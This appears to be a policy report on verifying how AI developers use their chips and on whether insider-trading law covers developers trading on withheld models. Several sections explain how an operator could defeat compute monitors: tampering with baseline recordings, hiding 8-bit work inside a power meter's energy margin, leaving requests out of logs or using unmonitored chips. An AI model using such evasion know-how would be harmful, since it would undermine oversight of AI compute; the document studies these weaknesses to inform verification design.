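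In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work that an operator was allowed to do and flagged anything that looked different, instead of teaching a classifier to recognise training. On one H200 GPU, this method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That is an excellent result for one chip, but at the same rate, a fleet of 500,000 chips would produce about 1.4 million false alarms a day. A verifier would have to monitor a small sample of chips or wait for a longer run of suspicious readings. An operator could also sabotage the recordings of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero.

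A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs by their power use, which rises and falls about once a second. In simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Other loads that rise and fall at a similar rate would also set off the alarm.

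All four methods could help divide a fleet's chip-hours between training and inference. But researchers designed the methods to find forbidden training, and the methods treat inference as harmless. The secret trading group is running inference on a finished model, so even a perfect classifier would put its work in the same category as a customer's chatbot conversations.

### Logs and random inspections

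Chips could also keep records of their own work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed such a system for enforcing rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would copy the model weights in its memory at random moments and save a hash, a short code that changes if the weights change. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips for tampering, ask the developer for the transcript behind each hash, and test whether the training it describes produces the matching weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that a developer couldn't hide chips from inspectors.

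Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a share *q* of the chips hold evidence and inspectors choose *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Shavit assumes that a chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, so about 95% of chips would save at least one in a month. If the trading group always used the same 1,250 of the 500,000 chips, *q* would be about 0.24%. Inspectors would have to examine about 970 chips for a 90% chance of finding one that the group used.

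Inspectors checking chips at random could therefore come across a use far too small for a 5% audit to detect. But they would have no reason to suspect it, because the fingerprint on the group's chip would match the withheld model, which the developer admits to having and which its researchers run on thousands of other chips.

Baker and colleagues describe a more detailed log that covers inference. Each chip would sign a certificate confirming that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. The chip would run only approved software, so the developer couldn't delete a certificate or avoid creating one.

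A limited version already exists, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to rely on. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in related Intel and AMD security technologies. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A verifier who doesn't trust the chips could re-run a sample of the logged work on other machines. For each sampled request, the developer would supply the model, the input, the output and the seed, which is a number that determines the random choices in word selection. The verifier would then check whether the model produces the same output.

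Rerunning a model on a recorded request often doesn't reproduce the recorded output, even when the developer is honest. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that small differences in hardware and software can change the output even with the same seed. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method that allows for such differences and still detects subtle changes in how a provider ran a model. Its experiments don't cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

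Re-running logged computations is a good way to catch false entries. Suppose the developer invents 0.25% of its log entries to explain the chip-hours that the trading group used. If each invented entry fails the check, a verifier who re-runs about 1,200 random entries has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Baker and colleagues describe subtler ways to exaggerate a log, such as submitting the same work twice or adding computations whose results nobody uses. But the developer doesn't need to falsify the log if it accurately records the group's requests as inference on the withheld model.

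### Work that never enters the log

The developer could also leave the group's requests out of the log. The verifier would then have to notice that the chips had done more work than the log showed. A power meter might help, since every operation takes energy, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that even a perfect meter could miss a great deal of hidden work.

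They measured an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. An operation on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on which numbers were involved. A dishonest developer can arrange to do its declared work at the low end of this range, while the verifier has to allow for the high end. The energy saved can pay for hidden operations on 8-bit numbers, which cost as little as 0.51 trillionths of a joule each. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, the most hidden work that could escape notice is the smaller of two limits:

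energy limit = 2.14*h* + 0.26

time limit = 2(1 − *h*)

In the energy limit, 2.14 is the energy saved on each declared operation (1.09) divided by the energy a hidden one uses (0.51). The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when it isn't computing. The time limit contains a 2 because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. When *h* is 0.42, both limits are about 1.16, so the meter could miss more hidden operations than the chip could perform if it did only declared work.

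This is a worst case, and a real developer might not achieve it. But Kimpson and colleagues also designed a schedule of work that matched the expected energy use while hiding at least 41% of the chip's capacity. With the most favourable restrictions, including the power to re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the limit falls to 5.9%. That is close to the error of the audit in the example, and it leaves room for more than 20 groups like the one with 200 traders.

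The group could also use chips that nobody is monitoring. Baker and colleagues aim to detect work on thousands of chips over several months, so 1,250 chips might be below the scale they aim to detect. There is plenty of capacity to rent outside the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. But the developer would have to copy its most valuable model to another company's machines, and a careful developer might think the risk of theft too great.

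### One request, several purposes

Even a complete and accurate log of computing wouldn't show why somebody used a model. Suppose an employee asks a withheld model to read a shipping company's latest report and predict its profit for the next quarter. A researcher might send that request to test the model's forecasting, somebody in purchasing to decide whether the company is a safe supplier, and a trader before buying the shares. These cases differ in who asked and what they did with the answer, but in each one the model processes the same words on the same kind of chip, and a signed certificate would be just as valid.

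Computing records sometimes contain hints about purpose. If the developer trained a special version of the model on ten years of share prices, the transcript in Shavit's system would include that data. The timing of internal requests might also help. A burst whenever companies publish their results, followed by quiet weekends, would fit a trading desk. It would also fit a team testing a product for banks, so the pattern would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove that the developer was trading.

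If an audit of computing use finds nothing, that should barely reduce suspicion of secret trading, because the group's share of computing in the example is only a twentieth of the audit's margin of error. The same result would be much stronger evidence against a hidden business that needed a tenth of the fleet.

### Privacy and security

The more a verifier records about computing, the more there is to steal or misuse. Monthly totals of chip-hours reveal little beyond the size of a developer's fleet. A log with the input and output of every request would contain customers' medical questions, legal drafts and unpublished code. If a regulator demanded such a log to look for hidden use by 200 traders, the log would also contain the private conversations of millions of other people.

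Physical measurements can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and have reconstructed users' text from the way some models divide their work. An employee of the inspectorate, or a hacker, could therefore use the recordings from an inspector's probe for spying.

As precautions, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the meters on site, under the developer's supervision, and that the developer take apart a random sample of meters to look for hidden functions. For logs, they suggest that both sides agree on a program that runs inside protected hardware and outputs only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this technique, known as confidential computing, with Anthropic, but the technique depends on the same kind of security features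 that researchers keep breaking.

How much monitoring slows a job depends on the method. Rahman and Tajdari's counters cause no measurable slowdown, but the more detailed monitoring tool they use for comparison adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. With that tool, a job that normally takes an hour would take at least 13 hours, so no developer could use it on its whole fleet.

Governments may accept these drawbacks to prevent dangerous training runs, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. The drawbacks are much harder to justify for finding secret trading, because even the most intrusive monitoring would leave an inspector unsure what the requests were for. Cloud providers could instead report each customer's monthly chip-hours, which would cost little and expose almost nobody's private data. An inspector could then check the developer's own records of who used the model against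 these totals.

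## What insider-trading law covers and how it could be extended

Even if an investigator proved that a developer had used a withheld model to make money on the stock market, the developer might not have broken US insider-trading law. The law lets people trade on better information than others have, provided they don't deceive someone who trusted them, and a developer that trades on its own discoveries may not have deceived anyone.

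### How American courts built the offence

Congress has never defined insider trading, as Verret and Lawrence note in *Introduction to SEC v. Panuwat*, an essay that criticises the law's latest expansion. Courts developed the offence from a 1934 statute against deception in securities trading and from Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under it. The original version of the offence applies to a company's own insiders. If a director of a mining company learns that its geologists have found copper, the director must disclose the find or abstain from buying the company's shares, because directors owe a duty of trust to the shareholders, including those who would be selling.

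The Supreme Court refused to extend this duty to everybody in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Vincent Chiarella worked for a printer that prepared documents for takeover bids. The bidders had disguised the names of their targets, but he worked them out from other details, bought the targets' shares and made about $30,000 once the bids became public. The court overturned his conviction because the sellers were strangers who had placed no trust in him, and having valuable nonpublic information didn't by itself create a duty to share it with them.

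In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled in favor of an analyst who had passed on inside information. A former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance company, told Raymond Dirks that fraud had vastly inflated the company's assets. Dirks investigated, found employees who confirmed it, and told investors, who sold more than $16 million of the shares before the fraud became public. The court held that someone who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached that duty by giving the tip, which requires that the insider benefit personally. The former officer had wanted only to expose the fraud, so Dirks had not taken on that duty. The court also worried that a broader rule would discourage analysts from questioning insiders, a practice that helps keep share prices accurate.

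*United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) added a second form of the offence, called misappropriation. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a bid for Pillsbury, a food company. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but the court held that he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly using their information. By the same reasoning, a person who tells the owner of the information about a planned trade has not deceived the owner, and so has not broken Rule 10b-5. This exception matters for AI developers because they usually own the information that they or their staff would trade on.

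### Shadow trading and the Panuwat case

O'Hagan traded on information about the company whose shares he bought. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, the SEC applied the misappropriation theory to shadow trading, which is using confidential information about one company to trade the securities of an economically linked company.

Matthew Panuwat was an executive at the drug company Medivation. In 2016, a few minutes after learning that Medivation would soon be bought, he began buying call options in another drug company, Incyte. The options gave him the right to buy Incyte's shares at a fixed price, and would make money only if the shares rose enough before the options expired. Incyte's shares rose by about 8% when the sale of Medivation became public. A jury found Panuwat liable for insider trading in April 2024. In September a judge refused a new trial and fined him $321,000, according to Law360's *Securities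 and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*. The law firm Patterson Belknap says the fine was three times his profit, so he had made about $107,000.

The SEC had to show that the news about Medivation was material to Incyte. The district court reasoned that both companies belonged to "a niche section of the biopharmaceutical market", according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*. If a large company pays a high price for one of a few similar firms, investors may expect a bid for another.

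Verret and Lawrence expect economists to argue in future cases about how to measure such a connection. Past correlation between two companies' share prices would be a poor test for AI releases, since a developer's and a publisher's shares may have no history of moving together. An event study would work better. If a legal publisher's shares fall 14% on the day a developer releases a legal tool, when a fall of 1% would be expected from the rest of the market, the release is a plausible cause of the other 13 points. However, an employee has to judge the connection before trading, when this measurement isn't yet available.

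The SEC also had to show that Panuwat had a duty to Medivation not to trade in Incyte. It relied mainly on Medivation's insider-trading policy, which barred employees from using confidential information to trade in the securities of "another publicly traded company", including competitors and partners. Panuwat argued that the policy covered only the types of company it listed, and that Incyte, which made different drugs for different cancers, did not fit any of them.

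A federal appeals court heard the case on 11 June 2026. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), published six days later while the ruling was still pending, reports that one judge called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch", while another thought its drafters "knew what they were doing". The law firm expected Panuwat to win a new trial at most. If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow-trading theory, according to The Regulatory Review.

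If an employee's duty not to trade depends partly on the employer's own policy, companies have an incentive to write a narrow policy. Verret and Lawrence suggest that a company can reduce the risk of shadow-trading cases by restricting trades only in its own securities. An AI developer that followed this advice could leave its staff freer to bet against the companies its next model will hurt. The SEC could still argue that any employee who receives confidential information has a duty not to exploit it, but the judges in Panuwat's appeal asked whether a written policy would override that duty.

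### The European approach

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids people to trade on inside information, even if nobody has broken a duty of trust. It defines inside information as precise, nonpublic information that relates directly or indirectly to a company or a financial instrument and would probably have a significant effect on the price if it became public. The ban covers directors, shareholders, employees and anyone else who knows, or ought to know, that they have inside information, so Chiarella would probably have lost under it.

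Under the regulation's preamble, research and estimates based on public data are not in themselves inside information, so an investor who studies a company's accounts more carefully than others can trade on the result. The preamble makes an exception for publications that the market routinely expects and that help to set prices, and for the views of a recognised commentator. If investors came to expect a developer's monthly AI forecast of company profits, the forecast could count as inside information until the developer published it, even if it were based entirely on public data.

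### Four traders

The fund in the earlier drug-company example used a withheld model to find errors in published trial results, then bet against the shares. This is almost certainly lawful in the United States, because the fund owed no duty to the investors who bought from it and nobody had given it the results in confidence. European law would normally allow the trade too.

The answer changes if some of the model's information came from customers. Suppose a law firm uploads a draft merger agreement to a developer's chatbot under a contract that promises confidentiality. If the developer's fund secretly uses the document to buy shares in the target, it does much the same as O'Hagan did. An investigator would need to know what information the model had, as well as who used it. A developer that sells its models to banks and law firms receives many secrets, so its claim to have used only public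 data deserves more checking than an ordinary hedge fund's.

Suppose the developer bets $100 million against a tax-software company three weeks before releasing a model that can do the company's work. The shares fall 12%, and the developer makes about $12 million. American insider-trading law probably allows this. The release plan is the developer's own information, so the developer can't misappropriate it, and it owes no duty to the other company's shareholders. Similarly, a company planning a takeover may, within limits, buy some of the target's shares before it announces a bid that will raise their price. The developer would face much greater legal risk if it bought its own shares before announcing a breakthrough, because it does owe a duty to the shareholders who sell to it.

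The tax-software trade would probably be unlawful in Europe if the company's shares were listed there. The planned release is nonpublic information that relates at least indirectly to the company and would move its share price. The regulation lets investors act on their own decision to buy or sell a share, but it has no similar exception for trading on a company's secret product plans. RELX, for example, is listed in Amsterdam, so the ban would cover a bet against its shares even by a trader in San Francisco. RELX's shares fell after Anthropic released legal tools in February 2026, but the fall doesn't suggest that anybody made such a bet.

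A developer's employee who secretly makes the same trade is in a worse position under American law than the developer. The employee has used the employer's confidential plans for private gain, which fits O'Hagan. Since the plans concern the developer's product and the trade is in another company's shares, the case also raises the questions in Panuwat's appeal. But if the developer has approved the trade, the employee hasn't deceived it. The same person could therefore lawfully make a trade for the company's trading desk but commit fraud by secretly making it on their own account. The rule protects the owner of the information, not the investors on the other side of the trade, who lose the same amount either way. In Europe, the employer's approval wouldn't affect whether the trade was lawful.

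A partner with selective access to a withheld model could use it to analyse public data and trade on the results. This is probably not insider trading, even if the partner's contract forbids it, as Project Glasswing's terms do. The partner could also trade on what it has learned about the model, such as its abilities or release date. If the partner has promised to keep this information confidential, trading on it may be misappropriation.

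A promise to keep information secret may not bar someone from trading on it, however. The SEC accused the investor Mark Cuban of selling shares in an internet company in 2004 after agreeing to keep its financing plans confidential. In 2009 a district judge dismissed the case because Cuban had agreed to keep the plans secret but not to refrain from trading. An appeals court revived the case without settling that question, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. A developer that wants to stop its partners from trading should therefore include an explicit ban in the contract.

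A developer could instead sell a hedge fund early access along with permission to trade. Thomson Reuters once sold early access to the results of a monthly survey of American consumers. The public got them at 10:00, ordinary subscribers at 9:55, and some high-speed traders two seconds before that. Thomson Reuters had paid for the right to distribute the survey, so its subscribers weren't misappropriating anything. It suspended the two-second service in 2013 during an investigation by New York's attorney general, which suggests a state official can sometimes act where the federal doctrine doesn't apply.

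### The Polymarket prosecution and developers' staff rules

Prediction markets give employees of AI developers a more direct way to profit from secrets, because traders can bet on a model's release date or on which company's model will lead a ranking. American authorities have begun to bring cases over trading on these markets. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that Spagnuolo used confidential Google data to bet on the company's annual list of popular searches.

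The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that Spagnuolo traded on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon", risking about $2.75 million between mid-October and early December 2025 and making about $1.2 million. The office also alleges that the search data came from an internal tool with a "Google Confidential" banner, and that Spagnuolo had certified an understanding of Google's confidentiality and ethics policies. No court has found these allegations to be true.

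The legal theory is that the defendant misappropriated information from Google. The commodities fraud charge relies on Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which resembles Rule 10b-5 but covers commodities and swaps. A swap can be a contract whose payout depends on an event with economic consequences. The CFTC filed a civil suit on the same day. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company. It also notes that the wire fraud charge requires only a scheme to obtain money or property, not a security or a commodity. This is probably why prosecutors stressed that the search data had commercial value to Google.

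On 2 September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They argued that the bets were gambling, not swaps, that the data had no commercial value to Google, and that the United States had no authority over an Italian in Zurich betting on a foreign platform. They didn't outright deny that he had profited from internal information, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The motion is the latest reported step in the case.

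A court may decide sooner, in another defendant's case, whether such bets are swaps. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American soldier, is accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that he is due to stand trial in New York and that the court has left the swaps question for the trial. A win for either defendant on that question wouldn't necessarily protect an employee who bet on a model's release. The release of a leading AI model affects the revenue of many companies, so its economic consequences are easier to show than those of a list of popular searches.

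AI developers have started to enforce their own rules. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. OpenAI said its policies forbid staff to use such information for personal gain. It didn't name the employee, and the finding came from an internal investigation, not a court. Google has placed Spagnuolo on leave. Both employees allegedly acted against their employer's interests, so these cases are little evidence of how either company would treat trading it had approved.

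Debevoise advises companies to make their staff-trading policies cover prediction markets, and to define confidential information broadly enough to include product launches and cybersecurity incidents. Outsiders can check some companies' policies. A company listed in the United States must file its insider-trading policy with its annual report, or explain why it has none, so Anthropic will probably have to do so in 2027. OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares in September, according to Axios. But the requirement concerns trading in the company's own securities, so a policy that didn't cover trading in the tax-software company's shares would satisfy it.

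### The cryptography announcement as a hypothetical

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The fall is not evidence that anybody traded in advance, because alarming news about cryptography would lower Bitcoin's price even if nobody had.

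The announcement is still a useful test of the law, because withheld models had produced information that moved a market. Suppose a developer makes a similar discovery, sells $50 million of bitcoin futures, and then publishes. If the price falls 8%, the developer makes $4 million. It found the weakness by studying published algorithms, it owns the discovery, and it owes no duty to holders of bitcoin. The CFTC's rule allows firms to trade on information they have lawfully obtained. A grain exporter, for example, can trade futures knowing how much grain it has just agreed to sell. The developer's trade might therefore be lawful in the United States, even though the public would probably object to it.

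The developer would face greater legal risk if it had agreed with a rival to keep the finding secret until a joint announcement. Trading before the announcement might misappropriate the rival's information, such as the fact that the rival had independently found a weakness too. An employee who secretly sold bitcoin would be misusing the employer's information, much as prosecutors allege in the Google case. A federal official who had received the advance warning would face separate bans on trading with nonpublic government information.

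An EU regulation on crypto-assets also bans insider dealing, again without requiring a breach of trust. The developer could argue that its discovery was research based on public data, but it would also know that it was about to make an announcement, which outsiders couldn't learn from any published algorithm.

Outsiders could also have made money honestly. On 2 December, three days before the joint statement, the National Security Agency publicly urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch to newer cryptography. An investor who read this, guessed that somebody had found a weakness and sold bitcoin would have been doing ordinary analysis. A well-timed sale on 3 December would therefore be weak evidence that the seller had inside information.

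Many discoveries by withheld models wouldn't be material. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a method for digital signatures, and another worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so an employee who knew about them early would have had little to trade on.

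### Four possible rules

Lawmakers who wanted to restrict trading with withheld models could adapt several existing rules. The table shows where each rule comes from and whether anyone has publicly argued for a similar rule at AI developers.

| Possible rule | Existing model | Who must follow the model now | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose or abstain | Insiders' duty under Rule 10b-5 | Companies and their insiders, when trading the company's own securities | Analogy only |
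| Trading blackout before a release | EU ban on managers' trades for 30 days before financial results, and similar policies at American companies | Managers, and staff whom a company's policy covers | Partial: Debevoise wants staff-trading rules to cover product launches, but doesn't propose a blackout |
| Reports of holdings and trades | Form 4, due within two business days, and Form 13F, due each quarter | Directors, senior executives and 10% shareholders (Form 4); managers of at least $100 million in US-listed shares (Form 13F) | Analogy only |
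| Equal access | Regulation FD, on selective disclosure | Listed companies that give material information to investors or analysts | Partial: Patel wants developers to release their internal models, but as a general policy and not a securities rule |

Verret and Lawrence want Congress to define insider trading, though they would prefer a narrower offence than the SEC's. The recent prediction-market cases have also prompted legislative and regulatory efforts, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. Any new rule for AI developers would have to cover the company, its affiliates and its owners, because otherwise a chief executive's private fund could make trades that the company was barred from making.

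A **disclose-or-abstain rule** would require a developer that planned a market-moving release to announce it before trading in the companies it was likely to affect. The SEC already has a similar rule for takeovers. If people learn of a planned bid from the bidder or the target, they may not trade on it, even if they have broken no duty. But that rule exempts the bidder, whereas one for AI would have to cover the developer, so Congress would probably need to authorise the new rule.

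The strongest objection to a ban on trading with withheld models is that trading on superior analysis is normally lawful, and for good reason. When the fund in the drug-company example bets against the shares, it pushes their inflated price towards their true value, so anyone who buys afterwards pays less for a company with bad data. Verret and Lawrence make a similar argument against shadow-trading cases, which they think would discourage the people who know an industry best from trading in it. Such a ban would also be hard to reconcile with the treatment of hedge funds, which lawfully keep their own forecasting models secret.

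This objection is convincing against a ban on using withheld models for analysis, but much weaker against a ban on trading ahead of one's own releases. The developer knows about the release because it chose the date, not because it studied the tax-software company, and it could correct the price at any time by announcing the release. A three-week delay gives it time to build a larger bet while investors keep buying at the old price.

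The rule's scope would be harder to settle. A general-purpose model could affect almost any company, and Verret and Lawrence ask whether traders would have to study share-price correlations before every purchase. The ban could cover only companies that the developer's own launch plans identify as competitors or likely losers, but staff might then avoid writing those names down. Alternatively, the rule could let the developer hold cash, government bonds and broad index funds, but no individual shares except those held through openly declared partnerships. This would be easy to follow and check, but it would stop the developer from making trades that correct the drug company's share price.

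Lawmakers could keep it legal to trade on a withheld model's analysis and require only that the developer tell its customers. Those customers may include investors who rent a weaker model from the developer while it trades against them. Brokers in the United States must tell customers when they are the buyer or seller in a customer's trade. A developer could similarly disclose that it trades for its own account using models its customers can't get. This notice wouldn't reveal the developer's trading strategy, but it might lead an investment firm to choose another supplier.

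A trading blackout would bar employees, and perhaps the developer itself, from trading certain securities from a set date until a model's release. Proving a violation would require showing only when the trade took place, not what the trader knew. Because the ban would be temporary, it would restrict lawful analysis less than a permanent one.

It is hard to choose when a trading blackout should start, because a frontier developer almost always has a withheld model, as OpenAI did even when it released GPT-6 Astra. A blackout that lasted as long as the company had any withheld model would almost never end. It could instead begin when management approves a launch date, but employees could then trade in the weeks before the approval, when many of them might already know how good the model was.

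A blackout can also reveal the secret it protects. If a developer told thousands of staff that they couldn't trade in accounting-software companies, some of them would guess why, and so might their friends. Investment banks deal with a similar problem by keeping a confidential watch list. Compliance officers check trades against the list without telling traders what is on it. A developer could do the same if its employees had to report their brokerage accounts. This would depend on the company's own compliance officers, who are more likely to stop a rogue engineer than a trading desk that the chief executive has approved.

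**Reports of holdings and trades.** A developer with a secret trading desk might already have to report the desk's shares on Form 13F if they were worth at least $100 million at the end of any month. The form applies to companies that invest for themselves as well as to fund managers, and the chip designer Nvidia files one. But it leaves out short positions, bitcoin and most futures, so it would not show the bet against the tax-software company or the sale of bitcoin futures. A desk that sold all its shares every evening would have none to report. A rule could close these gaps by requiring developers to report every trade, including those by affiliates.

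Developers would object that their trades are trade secrets. A competitor who saw every purchase could work out the strategy and copy it, and by Abramovitch's argument the edge would lose much of its value. Delaying disclosure would help. Form 13F is due 45 days after the end of a quarter, long after a fast trader's positions have changed, though disclosure would still hurt a fund that was building up a large position.

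Developers could instead report in confidence to a regulator, as many hedge-fund advisers already do. But confidential systems can leak. Hackers broke into the SEC's filing system in 2016, and the SEC later alleged that traders made more than $4 million from unpublished company results stolen in the attack. A database of AI developers' trades could also attract hackers. The risk is easier to accept if the reports omit the model's reasoning and arrive after the trades are over.

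Reporting wouldn't prevent lawful analysis or force a developer to release a dangerous model, but it also wouldn't make any trade unlawful. A regulator who saw that a developer had bet against the tax-software company before a release could tell lawmakers about the problem, but might have nothing to charge the developer with.

**Equal-access duties.** Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, bars listed companies from giving important news to favoured investors before everybody else. A company that deliberately tells a fund manager that its profits will be disappointing must tell the public at the same time. If it tells the fund manager by accident, it must usually tell the public within 24 hours. An equivalent rule for AI could require equal access to withheld models, or only to information about them.

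Equal access to the models would take away much of the advantage that worries Patel and other critics, but it could be dangerous. If a securities rule had required a general release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, criminals could have used it to find software flaws before the partners had repaired their systems. That risk seems to outweigh any gain in market fairness. A developer could be telling the truth about safety and still profit from the delay, so the safety argument justifies restricting access but doesn't justify trading while access is restricted.

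Equal information is easier to defend, and Regulation FD makes a useful exception for companies that share material news selectively with people who expressly agree to keep it confidential. A developer could similarly give chosen partners early access if it announced the programme and its partners, described the model's abilities in general terms, and made every partner promise not to trade on what it learned. A hospital that needed the model to find flaws in its software could still have it, while a hedge fund that wanted it for trading would lose most of its reason to join.

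Even a general description can help attackers or competitors by showing them what is possible. The joint statement of 5 December suggests that a developer can say something useful without revealing much. It disclosed that the weaknesses existed and were no immediate threat to the public, but not which algorithms had them. It also left investors uncertain about Bitcoin. And a public statement can't protect investors who trade before it appears, so the ban on trading would have to begin when the first outsider learns of the discovery, and apply to the developer as well.

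## What trading records can reveal

To enforce a ban on trading before a release, a regulator must find the trades and identify who placed them. American regulators can see nearly every US order for shares and options, but in January 2026 the SEC approved the removal of customers' names from its main database. How much the records reveal also depends on how a developer trades. The dates of its trades are a clue if it bets against a company shortly before an announcement that hurts that company. But if it profits steadily from better analysis, as the twelve-person desk does, its records look like those of any successful trading firm.

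### Who can see which trades

| Record | What it shows | Delay | Who can see it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 13F | Quarter-end holdings of managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares | Up to 45 days after the quarter | Everyone | Short positions, most futures, and shares bought and sold within the quarter |
| Form 13H | Identity and affiliates of large traders | Soon after they reach the threshold | SEC | The trades themselves |
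| Consolidated Audit Trail | Every order for US-listed shares and options | Next trading day | SEC, exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA | Names, bonds, futures, swaps and foreign markets |
| Blue sheets | Completed trades, with customers' names | About 10 business days after a request | SEC, exchanges and FINRA | Orders that never became trades |
| Kalshi's own records | Bets and customers' identities | None | Kalshi, and the CFTC if it asks | Bets on other sites |
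| Public blockchains | Every transfer between wallets | Minutes | Everyone | Owners' names |

The Consolidated Audit Trail is the most complete of these. Exchanges and brokers report each order to it, along with any change, cancellation or resulting trade. It received 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

The SEC's January decision, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), removes names, addresses and tax numbers for companies and foreigners as well as American individuals. Each customer keeps an anonymous identifier that is the same at every broker, so an investigator can follow one customer's trades across the whole market, then ask a broker for the name.

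Starting from a developer's name is harder because investigators can't search the audit trail by name. Someone first has to find a broker that has the developer as a customer. Investigators can then use that account to find the developer's trades through every other broker, but not a sister company's trades, because the sister company is a separate customer with its own identifier.

Form 13H could supply some of the missing names. Anyone who trades at least $20 million or two million shares in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must file it to register with the SEC as a large trader. Trades by companies the trader controls count toward these thresholds. A developer with a busy trading desk should therefore already have filed one, although the SEC doesn't publish the forms.

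A developer could make the $100 million bet against the tax-software company without having to register under this rule. Spread over the 15 trading days before the release, the bet comes to about $6.7 million a day, so a developer that traded nothing else would stay below both dollar thresholds. In April the SEC asked whether to raise them to $100 million a day and $1 billion a month. If it raised them that far, a desk that traded $40 million every day would no longer have to register.

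The SEC also wants to run the audit trail instead of leaving it to the exchanges. Under its proposal of 20 November, brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same data, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, which would help investigators tell whether a trade came before or after an announcement. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has set no date for a final rule, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

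A developer can also trade in ways that the audit trail doesn't capture. Suppose it signs a swap under which a bank pays it if the tax-software company's shares fall. The bank sells shares short to protect itself, and the audit trail records the bank's order. The bank reports the swap to a separate database, which regulators can search but the public can't search by name. Archegos, a private investment firm, used swaps to build very large positions that other investors couldn't see. Its banks lost more than $10 billion when it collapsed in 2021.

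Private funds send regulators a confidential report called Form PF, but it mostly contains totals rather than individual trades. To get records of trades on foreign exchanges, the SEC usually has to ask another country's regulator. But foreign rules sometimes require more disclosure than American ones. In the EU, for example, an investor must publish a short position once it reaches 0.5% of a company's shares.

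### Prediction markets and blockchains

Kalshi knows who its customers are, so it can look for insiders. It checks suspicious bettors against social media and employment records, and compares customers' names with lists of campaign staff, who are barred from betting on elections. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Its head of enforcement says the name checks have prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading. These are the company's own figures, published while Congress was threatening a crackdown. Such checks might catch an engineer who bet on a model's release date under their own name, but would be much less likely to catch a company whose name doesn't reveal who owns it.

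Polymarket settles bets on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what each wallet bought and when. A reporter could list every wallet that correctly predicted five model releases in a row. But if 10,000 wallets guessed at random between two answers each time, about 310 would get all five right. One person can also own many wallets, and investigators often learn who owns a wallet only when money moves to an exchange that has checked the customer's identity.

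*Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports the chief executive's argument that transparent trading helps expose insiders. Public records let more people search for suspicious bets, but someone still has to connect each bet to a person.

### Measuring the fall in IBM's shares

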